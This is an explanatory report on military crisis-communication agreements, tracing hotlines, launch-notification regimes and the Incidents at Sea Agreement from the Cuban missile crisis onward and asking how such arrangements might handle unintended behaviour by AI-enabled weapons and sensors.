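# Crisis-communication agreements between militaries for AI-enabled systems, and their nuclear precedents

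## What a crisis-communication agreement does

A crisis-communication agreement sets out when, how and through whom two rival states contact each other in a dangerous situation. The first was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, US warships were stopping vessels bound for the island, and the leaders on both sides wanted to avoid a nuclear war but had no quick way to reach each other.

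On 26 October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President John F. Kennedy a deal in which Soviet ships would carry no arms to Cuba if the United States declared that it would not invade. A messenger delivered the letter, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, or 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The embassy dated its cabled translation 7 p.m. Moscow time. The text reached the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, about eleven and a half hours after the letter reached the embassy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* attributes the whole delay to translation, transmission to the State Department and delivery to the White House.

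Soviet diplomats in Washington depended on a Western Union messenger to carry their telegrams to the company's office. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who remembered praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. By 28 October both leaders were working around the official route. Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles, and Kennedy replied to the broadcast because the official text had still not reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

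Slow channels also tempted people to improvise, and a fast message from someone without authority can mislead as badly as a late one. On the day of Khrushchev's letter, the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington, who went by the name Alexander Fomin, invited the television reporter John Scali to lunch and suggested a similar bargain. Kennedy's advisers assumed the two offers were coordinated, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Fomin was acting on his own initiative and they matched by chance.

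The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two governments created the Washington–Moscow hotline by signing the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) on 20 June. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes its goal as quick, reliable, secure, accurate and authoritative contact between the highest levels of government. Its main purpose was to prevent a war, but strategists also saw two uses for it during one. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a war stays limited only if both sides understand the limits, which somebody has to communicate, and that ending an unwanted nuclear war would also depend on communication.

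### The parts of an agreement

The 1963 memorandum gave the two governments a communications link and left them to decide when to use it. US negotiators had argued that listing the situations in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. The same governments later listed them in the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which specialists usually call the Accident Measures Agreement. They added standard message content and permanent offices in the late 1980s. Together, these texts show the six parts that a complete agreement needs.

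| Part | What it settles | US–Soviet example |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Which governments or commands owe each other a message | The two governments |
| Triggers | Which events oblige or entitle a party to send one | An unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation (1971) |
| Message format | Which facts the message must contain | Planned date, launch area and impact area of a missile launch (1988) |
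| Channel | Which link carries it | The hotline for urgent matters, any other channel, including diplomatic ones, for the rest (1971) |
| Responsible offices | Who sends, receives and passes it upward | A Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital (1987) |
| Review | When the parties meet to discuss problems and amendments | Consultations by mutual agreement (1971) |

A trigger is the event or threshold that obliges or entitles a party to send a message, and defining triggers is most of the difficulty in drafting an agreement. Under the 1971 agreement, each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that may involve a nuclear detonation. Each must also give immediate notice if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. These duties apply only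 if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the side that would have to send the message usually judges whether that condition is met. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side may inform the other or ask for information, but need not.

Planned missile launches leave less room for judgement because the planners know the flight path in advance. A party must announce a launch beforehand if the missile will fly beyond that party's national territory in the direction of the other party. In a 1987 protocol, the two governments agreed to send these routine notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, so that a known office on each side would expect them.

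### Hotlines, notifications, conduct rules and arms control

A hotline is a standing, dedicated text or voice link between two governments or commands, though writers on the subject often use the word more broadly. It allows contact but does not require it. A notification is a message in an agreed format that one side has promised to send when a listed event happens or is planned. It can go over a hotline, but an embassy or a dedicated office can deliver it just as well if time allows. A government that stays silent about a listed event breaks a promise if it has accepted a duty to notify, but not if it has only a hotline.

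Rules of conduct tell the crews of ships and aircraft how to behave when they meet a rival's forces, and a captain can follow them without consulting the capital. The best-known model is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. These rules aim to prevent incidents, whereas a notification explains one that has happened or is about to happen.

Arms control, in the narrow sense, limits the number or type of weapons a state may have, or where it may put them. The term was once used more loosely. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament", and Miller counts it as the first bilateral arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, although neither gave up any weapons. The narrow sense is more useful here because a state can accept a duty to explain an accident without giving up any capability, which is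 much less to ask than a limit on its weapons.

Hotlines, notifications and conduct rules are confidence-building measures, which make a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines these measures as voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, and includes the AI incident channel that the United States and China discussed in 2026. "Non-binding" describes that proposal better than it describes the Cold War agreements, in which the parties "undertake" to notify each other.

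A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written arrangement between governments or armed forces that is often not legally binding, while a treaty binds its parties under international law. A document's title alone does not determine which it is. For example, the hotline memorandum, published as the State Department's *Direct communications link, memorandum of understanding* (1963), appears in the US government's treaty series and has a date of entry into force, as a treaty does.

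### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, describes escalation risk as the probability and consequences of an enemy responding to one's actions with more intense force, or by widening the confrontation to new capabilities, targets or domains. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), from the research organisation RAND, divides escalation into deliberate, accidental and inadvertent. When a government escalates deliberately, a better link to its rival may only carry the threat. Crisis-communication agreements mainly address accidental and inadvertent escalation, both of which nearly happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

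Accidental escalation happens when a conflict grows because of an act that nobody in authority intended. On 27 October 1962, Captain Charles Maultsby, the pilot of a US reconnaissance plane, strayed over Soviet territory, ran out of fuel and had to glide back to Alaska, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010). Nobody in Washington had intended the incursion. The next day, Khrushchev pointed out in his *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". Kennedy replied that the pilot had made a navigational error, a simple and believable explanation that came after the danger had passed.

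Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something without foreseeing how the other will interpret it, and the conflict grows as a result. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy planned to drop practice depth charges, which are small explosives, to signal Soviet submarines near Cuba to surface. Officials saw the risk and tried to warn the Soviets. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, the State Department gave an order on 23 October to deliver the "Submarine Surfacing and Identification Procedures" to the Soviet government. The notice described the signals as harmless, but the Soviet captains never received it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis When Soviet Subs Nearly Used Nuclear Arms*.

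Four days later US forces brought the submarine B-59 to the surface. During the confrontation its captain, Savitsky, mistook American signals for an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive, another officer, Arkhipov, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him, and the order never reached the man in charge of the torpedo. The Archive also records that John Peterson, a US officer who took part in the hunt, acknowledged at a 2002 conference in Havana that the charges might have sounded very different to the sailors below.

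In the B-59 case, the United States had written its notification in advance, in plain terms, and addressed it to the right government, but the message failed to get from Moscow to the submarine's crew. An agreement between governments protects against a misreading at sea only if each government can pass the message on to the people who control the weapons.

A serious objection to basing policy on near misses is that truly inadvertent wars are rare. CNAS (2024) argues this, and adds that history has few examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. That seems right, but a leader can authorise a war because of a misreading, and such a war would look deliberate in the records. The objection therefore applies much less to wars that someone chooses on false information than to wars that start without a decision. Supporters of these agreements still have only weak evidence,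 because near misses show that a danger existed but not how often a message would have removed it.

### Nuclear command as a chain

The stray plane was dangerous because a report of it could have led to a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, links and procedures used to warn, order and restrain nuclear forces. Crawford (2025), in *The Need for an International law-Informed Code of Conduct*, includes policy and law, because they too govern when, why, how and by whom a launch decision is made and carried out.

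It helps to think of NC3 as a chain with five links:

1. Sensors, such as radars and satellites, pick up a launch, an aircraft or an explosion.
2. Officers and their computers assess the signal: whether it is real, what the object is, where it came from and where it is going.
3. A political leader, or somebody with authority from that leader, decides how to respond.
4. Staff turn the decision into a coded order and send it.
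5. The forces check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

Each step relies on the one before it, so if the assessment is wrong, everyone further along may do their job perfectly and still produce a disaster. A message from the rival is most useful early, while officers are still working out what they have seen. That is why the 1971 agreement has a trigger for unidentified objects on warning systems, before anyone has drawn a conclusion about them. A hotline between leaders comes in later, at the decision. Its drawback, according to Miller, is that it bypasses the normal policy process and can leave most of the government and the military out of the exchange, at least for a time. Once forces have launched a missile, an explanation cannot undo the launch, but it can still affect the other side's reply.

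### What AI changes

An AI-enabled system is a weapon, sensor or command system in which a trained model detects, classifies, recommends or acts. Such systems can enter the chain at several points, and can start a crisis far from any nuclear weapon. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, uses Cold War thinking on inadvertent escalation to examine whether AI raises the risk. There are three reasons to expect AI to make the task of a crisis-communication agreement harder.

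Autonomous systems may cause more events that no commander intended, because they encounter situations that their testers did not foresee. Ruhl gives the example of a US drone that malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell the Chinese military quickly that the drone's behavior was unintended. An AI incident is an event like this, in which an AI-enabled system behaves in a way that its operator did not intend and that another state could notice or be harmed by.

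Militaries may also have less time to explain themselves. Ruhl reports that Chinese experts write of a "battlefield singularity" and Western experts of "hyperwar", both meaning fighting so fast that humans lose control of events. In 1962 a delay of eleven and a half hours was dangerous but survivable, because people on both sides were also taking hours to decide. If machines detect and respond within seconds, even a message that arrives in ten minutes may be out of date.

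The cause of an event may be harder to establish, too. Kennedy could tell Khrushchev that a pilot had lost his way, and Khrushchev knew what that meant. The operator of a misbehaving model may not know for days why it acted as it did, so it can honestly do little more than deny that it meant the act, and a government that did mean it could say the same. The rival has to consider whether the act was a deliberate probe, a cyberattack by a third country, or a system doing exactly what its commander wanted.

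Crisis-communication agreements were built for human mistakes, and it is unclear whether they can also cover machine errors. They have always covered machines to some extent: the State Department's commentary on the 1971 agreement gave "technical malfunction or human failure" as possible causes of a nuclear disaster, and the trigger for missile warning systems concerns equipment readings. But a malfunction in that sense is a fault, and engineers can look for the part that failed. A trained model can pick the wrong target without any such fault, and its operator then cannot attribute the error to a broken component or a lost pilot.

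## How nuclear-armed states have used such agreements

Nuclear-armed states have told each other about planned missile launches for decades, even as most of their arms control treaties collapsed. They have been much worse at notifying each other of accidents and other unexpected events. The most ambitious scheme, a joint US–Russian warning centre in Moscow, never opened. Whether these arrangements work depends mostly on how much a government has to reveal and whether it has to do so during a crisis.

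None of these agreements governs who may order a nuclear launch. They supply information to the officers who assess warnings, the second link in the NC3 chain, or to the leaders who decide how to respond. Article 1 of the 1971 Accident Measures Agreement (State Department text) commits each side to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons "as it deems necessary". That wording leaves each government in charge of its own safeguards and of the authority to launch.

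### The Washington–Moscow hotline

The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) set up the US-Soviet hotline "for use in time of emergency". It gives no other condition for using the link and sets no message format. Each government maintains the link on its own territory and must deliver the other side's messages promptly to its head of government. The delivery requirement addressed the kind of delay that Khrushchev's letter had met in October 1962.

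An annex describes the equipment. Messages travelled between Washington and Moscow by telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Operators used a radio circuit through Tangier to coordinate their work, and to send messages if the cable failed. The terminals handled only text. Each side wrote in its own language, so the recipient's translators could start on the original as soon as it arrived.

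Each side gave the other, free of charge, four sets of teleprinters for the giver's language and a year's spare parts. The Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States. Each government prepared the code tapes for its own outgoing messages and handed them to the other government's embassy in its own capital. The United States paid the rent for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, and they shared the cost of the part between London and Helsinki.

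Later upgrades to the link took years. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, but these did not enter service until 1978, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). President Ronald Reagan proposed adding facsimile machines in May 1983, and they were working by 1986. They were faster than the teleprinters and could send maps and charts, which often show where a fleet is or where a missile will land better than words. The 1984 agreement required machines of the same make and model at both ends. It also required successful tests over one satellite system and the cable before operators extended the service to the other satellite system. Operators also received a separate text channel for coordinating transmissions, with a printer to keep a record.

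During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding US fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The ships were moving deliberately, so the risk was inadvertent escalation if Moscow misread their purpose. The two governments had not agreed to announce such movements, so the message depended on someone in Washington seeing the risk. Leaders used the hotline again during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 and, according to Ruhl, during the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

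The official US history published with the memorandum concludes that the link "has proved its worth". That judgement is reasonable, but it comes from one of the governments that built the link. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages are secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without the hotline. The public cases show that leaders wanted a direct link even when their embassies were open. They provide little evidence of how the link would perform in a war between the two countries it connects, because US and Soviet forces were not fighting each other in any of these cases.

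*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 more hotlines that states and alliances set up between 1966 and 2024. The first two were French and British links to Moscow.

### Reporting accidents and unexplained signals

The 1971 agreement supplemented the hotline by committing the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange information about certain dangers. It put no new limits on the forces that caused those dangers. During the talks, Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action against attacks by third countries, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. US negotiators instead proposed a list of notifications, which the final text follows closely.

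Article 3, on warning systems, contains the duty most closely connected to NC3. It covers "detection by missile warning systems of unidentified objects" and "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". An unidentified object might be a satellite, a piece of debris, a research rocket or a missile. Interference might be a technical fault or an attempt to blind a state's radars before an attack. In both cases, the rival may know something that would help officers interpret the signal.

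A state has to send this message when it has the most reason to suspect the recipient. If its officers think an attack is beginning, they may not want to tell the attacker what their radars can detect or which of their links are failing. The duty is therefore least likely to work when the officers believe the alarm, and likely to work best when they already doubt it and want help dismissing it.

Under Article 2, if an incident may involve a nuclear detonation, the side whose weapon is involved must also immediately try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it without causing damage. The agreement has no standard form for any of these messages, so an official reporting an accident would have to decide under pressure which facts to include.

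The agreement served as a model for others. France signed a similar one with the Soviet Union in 1976 and Britain did so in 1977, but neither agreement required the parties to announce missile launches. India and Pakistan signed their own in 2007.

### Launch notices and the offices that send them

In November 1983 a working group in the US Congress proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. They would handle notices under the agreements of 1971 and 1972, exchange information in normal times and provide a reliable channel in a crisis. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to study the idea, and in September 1987 their governments signed the agreement that created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Other agreements determine when the centres, which are staffed by translators and specialists, must send notices. Over time the two governments also gave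 them most of their other arms control messages. The staff on each side therefore handle real messages regularly, unlike the users of an emergency hotline.

The most successful of these notices concern planned missile launches. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) describes gaps in the earlier rules. The 1971 agreement covered only launches beyond national territory and towards the other party. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, each side warned sailors and pilots away from danger areas but did not have to say that the danger was a missile. SALT II, a 1979 arms control treaty, would have covered more launches, but it never took effect and excluded submarine-launched missiles.

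In the 1980s, negotiators drafted a fuller system of launch notices as part of START, the treaty on strategic nuclear arms. In May 1988 the United States proposed signing the launch-notice provisions separately. The Soviet Union agreed, and the foreign ministers signed them on 31 May, three years before START was ready.

At least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile, a state must send the planned date, launch area and impact area through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The notice stays valid for four days from the planned date. The state does not need to send another message if it delays the launch within that period or cancels it.

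The drafters also limited what a notice reveals. For a launch from a submarine, the sender names only a body of water, such as a sea or bay, or a quadrant covering about a quarter of an ocean. This is precise enough to help a warning officer without helping anyone hunt the submarine. The sender also chooses the size of the impact area, and describes it by giving either the coordinates of its boundary points or a centre and a radius.

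When a radar or satellite detects a launch, officers can compare it with the notices they have received. If the date, place and direction match, the launch is most likely a test. A state planning an attack could send a false notice, so a match does not prove that the launch is harmless. But a notice for one missile would not explain fifty, so there is little scope for deception.

Alberque and colleagues judge the record solid and found no reports of disruption, although most information about compliance is confidential. The notices have also continued when relations were very bad. Russia stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, in February 2023, but says it kept sending launch notices. In November 2024 it notified the United States before firing an Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. This went beyond the usual practice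 of announcing tests, and Russia describes the Oreshnik as a medium-range missile, a type the 1988 agreement does not cover. Moscow apparently wanted to make sure that Washington did not mistake the target, even while it was attacking a country that Washington was arming.

A related 1989 agreement requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice, through the same centres, of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year. It also began as part of the START talks, and the two governments have used it regularly.

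### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Alberque and colleagues recount that in January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile attack from US submarines. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance. The notice reached the Russian government but did not prevent the false alarm, because nobody passed it on to the radar crews who watched for missiles. Russia did not retaliate.

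The 1988 agreement could not have helped, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is not a strategic missile. The launch did resemble the situation in Article 3 of the 1971 agreement, in which a warning system detects an unidentified object, but Russia already had the explanation it needed. As with the submarine B-59 in 1962, the message reached the recipient's government but not the people within it who needed it.

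The agreements do little to ensure that messages reach the military units that need them. The hotline memorandum requires each side to deliver messages to its head of government. The agreements of 1971 and 1988 do not require either side to pass a notice on to radar crews or any other military unit, so whether a notice reaches them depends on each country's internal procedures, which its rival cannot inspect.

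### The joint warning centre that never opened

After the 1995 alarm, the United States and Russia looked for ways to share what their warning systems detected. In September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to develop a continuous exchange of information on missile and space launches. Each side would send the data to the other's national warning centre, and they might also set up a joint centre. Their stated aim was to reduce the danger of a launch caused by a "false warning of attack".

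A June 2000 memorandum provided for the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and nineteen Russians were to run it around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support. For each ballistic missile launch, the two countries would exchange the time and area of launch, the general class of missile, its direction, and the time and area of impact. The centre would start with ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles and add shorter-range missiles in two further phases. It would also cover some launches by third countries.

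The joint centre would have given each side data from a second set of sensors, which could confirm or correct what its own showed. A launch notice, by contrast, contains only what the launching state chooses to announce, and it is useless if that state forgets, lies or has no agreement with the recipient. In 1995, US officers at such a centre might have been able to tell their Russian counterparts within minutes that US satellites showed a single rocket from Norway. The centre would have been more closely connected to assessing warnings than any other arrangement in this history, but it too would have left launch decisions to each government.

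A companion memorandum of December 2000 would have extended the launch notices to space rockets and many more missiles, and would also have required each side to report within 48 hours after a launch. Neither the centre nor the wider notices went into operation. The memorandum on the centre needed a further agreement to complete it, and talks on that agreement stalled in 2001 when George W. Bush became president and gave priority to missile defence. The two sides also disagreed about funding, liability and taxes. Russia then refused to carry out the notification memorandum while the United States and NATO were building missile defences in Europe. Further talks under President Barack Obama made little progress, and the governments gave up after Russia violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

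Alberque and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail. The history fits their view, although there are few cases and timing also mattered. The 1988 agreement took effect the day it was signed, used existing offices and required no construction. The joint centre needed a building, staff, money and years of goodwill, and each gave the two governments another chance to disagree.

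### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and because they share a disputed border, a missile may need only minutes to reach its target. Their oldest military link is a hotline between the two directors general of military operations, the senior officers in charge of current operations. Most accounts date it to soon after the 1971 war, though some give 1965, and Alberque and colleagues could not find a written agreement for it. The prime ministers have also had hotlines at times, but have often ignored or suspended them during crises.

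India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In the Lahore memorandum of February 1999, they promised to negotiate several agreements, including ones on missile tests, nuclear accidents and a better hotline. They did not sign the agreement on missile tests until October 2005, or the one on nuclear accidents until February 2007.

Under the 2005 agreement, each side must announce a flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile at least 72 hours before the start of a five-day launch window. The notice travels through the foreign ministries and the high commissions (the two countries' embassies), and the testing state must also issue the usual warnings to ships and aircraft. Test sites and flight paths must stay at least 40 kilometres from the border and from the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and missiles must land at least 75 kilometres from both. These distances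 help even if a notice does not arrive, because a missile that stays well away from the border looks less like an attack.

The agreement has large gaps. It does not cover cruise missiles, air-defence missiles, anti-satellite weapons or missiles launched from a submerged submarine. A state may fire several missiles in one window, which could let it disguise an attack as a test. Officials interviewed for the study in both capitals said each side has complained that the other failed to announce some launches. Still, the agreement has survived several crises, as has an older one under which the two countries have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992.

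On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. India did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan, and it publicly acknowledged the accident about 48 hours later. Until then Pakistan had to interpret the event on its own, and some of its leaders still maintain that India launched the missile deliberately, as a provocation or a test.

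India's silence did not breach the 2005 agreement, which covers planned tests of ballistic missiles. The 2007 agreement, by its title, concerns accidents "related to nuclear weapons", and is hard to apply to a stray cruise missile without a nuclear warhead. But India had working hotlines and could have called. Of all the cases here, this one most resembles the AI incidents that governments now worry about, because a weapon did something its owner had not intended, the rival noticed, and the owner had a hotline but no clear duty to use it. A prompt call might not have convinced everyone in Islamabad, but two days of silence made even a true explanation harder to believe.

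In May 2025, the two directors general used the commanders' hotline to agree to stop firing after four days of strikes. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists that spring as the latest occasion on which the United States facilitated risk reduction between India and Pakistan. The hotline did better than in 2022 partly because both sides wanted the fighting to end and needed a way to settle the details. In 2022 only India knew what had happened, and a call would have meant admitting an embarrassing mistake to its main rival.

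### China and Russia

China and Russia reached their launch agreement in October 2009, after Russia pressed for it. The two countries had already promised not to aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. But China fires most of its test ICBMs to the north or north-east, towards Russian territory, and Russia wanted to know about the tests beforehand.

Under their launch-notification agreement, China must announce launches of ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 kilometres if it fires them to the west, north-west, north or north-east. Russia must do the same for launches to the east, north-east, south and south-east. Both must announce space launches in any direction. A notice gives the category of missile or rocket, the launch area, the date and the time, and for a ballistic missile also the expected impact area. Each side must send the notice between 24 hours and 30 days before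 the launch and report again within 48 hours after it. Both keep the notices confidential, and they meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working.

Each side may also leave one launch unannounced during the first five years of the agreement, and two a year after that. This makes the system less useful to warning officers, who cannot treat every unannounced launch as a sign of trouble, but it may have made the agreement easier to accept for two governments that value secrecy. Technology has also weakened the rules on launch direction. In 2021 China tested a system that could reach Russia even if launched the opposite way around the globe.

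Russia and China's agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile launches was originally set to last ten years. Their defence ministers signed a ten-year extension by video link in December 2020 (Zhang 2020, *Agreement on missiles extended by 10 years*). Russia's lower house ratified the extension the following October, and the agreement now runs until 16 December 2030, according to TASS's *Russia’s lower house extends ballistic missile launch notification deal with China*.

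The table compares these rules with those of the unused US–Russian memorandum of December 2000 and the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code on ballistic missiles with 145 member states.

| Arrangement | Launches covered | Minimum notice | Launch window or validity | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | All ICBMs and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | 4 days | Shorter-range and cruise missiles |
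| US–Russian, December 2000 | Ballistic missiles that fly further and higher than 500 km; space rockets | 24 hours | 4 days, with extensions | Never went into operation |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | None fixed | The sender states a window | China, Pakistan and North Korea are not members |
| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours | 5 days | Cruise missiles and launches from submerged submarines |
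| China–Russia, 2009 | Missiles with a range above 2,000 km in listed directions; all space rockets | 24 hours | 14 days | Other directions and the permitted exemptions |

### What still runs after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits informally for a year, but the United States did not respond (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. His statement concerns the number of weapons and does not restore the treaty's exchanges of information.

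Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their forces twice a year and regularly notified each other when strategic nuclear forces moved, according to Reaching Critical Will's *No more New START*. Much of this ended in February 2023, when Russia stopped implementing the treaty. The treaty's later expiry removed the legal basis for resuming the exchanges.

Launch notices continued because the 1988 agreement does not depend on New START. It has no end date, and a party must give twelve months' written notice to leave. Before New START expired, the State Department had described both the 1988 agreement and the 1989 agreement on exercises as in force "independent of New START". In August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said Russia still sends launch notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять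 о пусках ракет* (2026). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) also counts the US–Russian, Russian–Chinese and Indian–Pakistani arrangements as operational.

Neither the hotline nor the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers arose as part of a formal treaty, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. The 1971 and 1988 agreements have no expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russian officials have repeated their commitment to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication, and a bill in the US House of Representatives, H.R. 8086, would write the American centre into law.

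The 1988 agreement on launch notices covers the date, launch area and impact area. START I, the 1991 treaty, added the name of the missile type and access to the data that a missile transmits in flight. The rules on flight data ended with that treaty in December 2009, but the 1988 notices have continued because they were signed separately. Putting a notification duty inside an arms control treaty can make it more detailed, but the duty may then end for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

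The largest gap is between the United States and China, which have military telephone lines but no agreement on launch notices. China informed several countries, including the United States, before it fired an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024. It also gave notice of a submarine-launched test in July 2026, but the US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and had too little detail. On 11 August, the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. According to the text published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry, notices should include the general class of missile, the launch window and the launch area, among other details.

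China's ambassador rejected the call as political and said that the earlier notices had been voluntary and created no obligation. Alberque and colleagues suggest that Beijing fears a notice would help US intelligence prepare for the test and collect data on it. That is plausible, but China has accepted regular notices to Russia since 2009, so it evidently does not object to the practice in general. A US proposal for launch notices among the five recognised nuclear powers had not won agreement by May 2026, and the American, Russian and Chinese presidents set out no steps for the dialogue on nuclear risks they announced in November, as Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports. For now, the United States depends on China choosing to give notice each time, and a warning officer who has received no notice cannot tell whether its absence means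 anything.

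## How armed forces have used lines and conduct rules below the nuclear level

Most of the dangerous encounters between rival armed forces involve ships and aircraft rather than nuclear missiles, and captains, pilots and duty officers have to handle them. The US and Soviet navies agreed on rules for such encounters in 1972, and kept meeting to discuss them through some of the worst years of the Cold War. The United States and China have since adopted many of the same rules, with less success. Both navies in 1972 wanted their encounters to be safe, which is a bigger difference between the two cases than the wording of the rules, much of which is the same.

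### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, US and Soviet ships bumped each other on purpose, and aircraft flew low over warships and practised attacks on them. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes at the aircraft carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew, as Pedrozo recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). The United States proposed talks that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US Navy Secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

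Most of the agreement consists of rules of conduct. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), ships must stay well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations. They must also keep out of the way of ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. A ship watching a rival must keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

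Other provisions concern communication. Ships use international signals, or signals the two navies have agreed on, to show what they are about to do. Each side gives mariners three to five days' warning of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision or other incident, the US Navy passes information to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy passes it to the US naval attaché in Moscow. This lets the navies deal with each other without going through their foreign ministries.

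The negotiators set no minimum distance between ships but told a committee to study whether fixed distances would work in practice. At US insistence, they also left out encounters between submarines, according to the reference article *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. A protocol of May 1973 added a ban on simulated attacks against the other side's merchant ships. By 2016, other pairs of states had signed ten more agreements on the same model.

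### The annual review

The 1972 agreement requires the two sides to meet at least once a year. The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Winkler (2016) reports in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the head of the US delegation, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, told his officers not to posture or hunt for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. The meeting produced the protocol on merchant ships.

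At a review, each navy raised the incidents it had documented over the past year, and the two delegations kept the discussion private. A U.S. Naval Institute article describes a special US Navy stamp that restricted the review papers to American and Soviet readers. Privacy made it easier to admit mistakes. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral conceding that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him.

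The reviews also changed how both navies behaved. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about how US fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) gives this account and shows that the meetings came close to lapsing.

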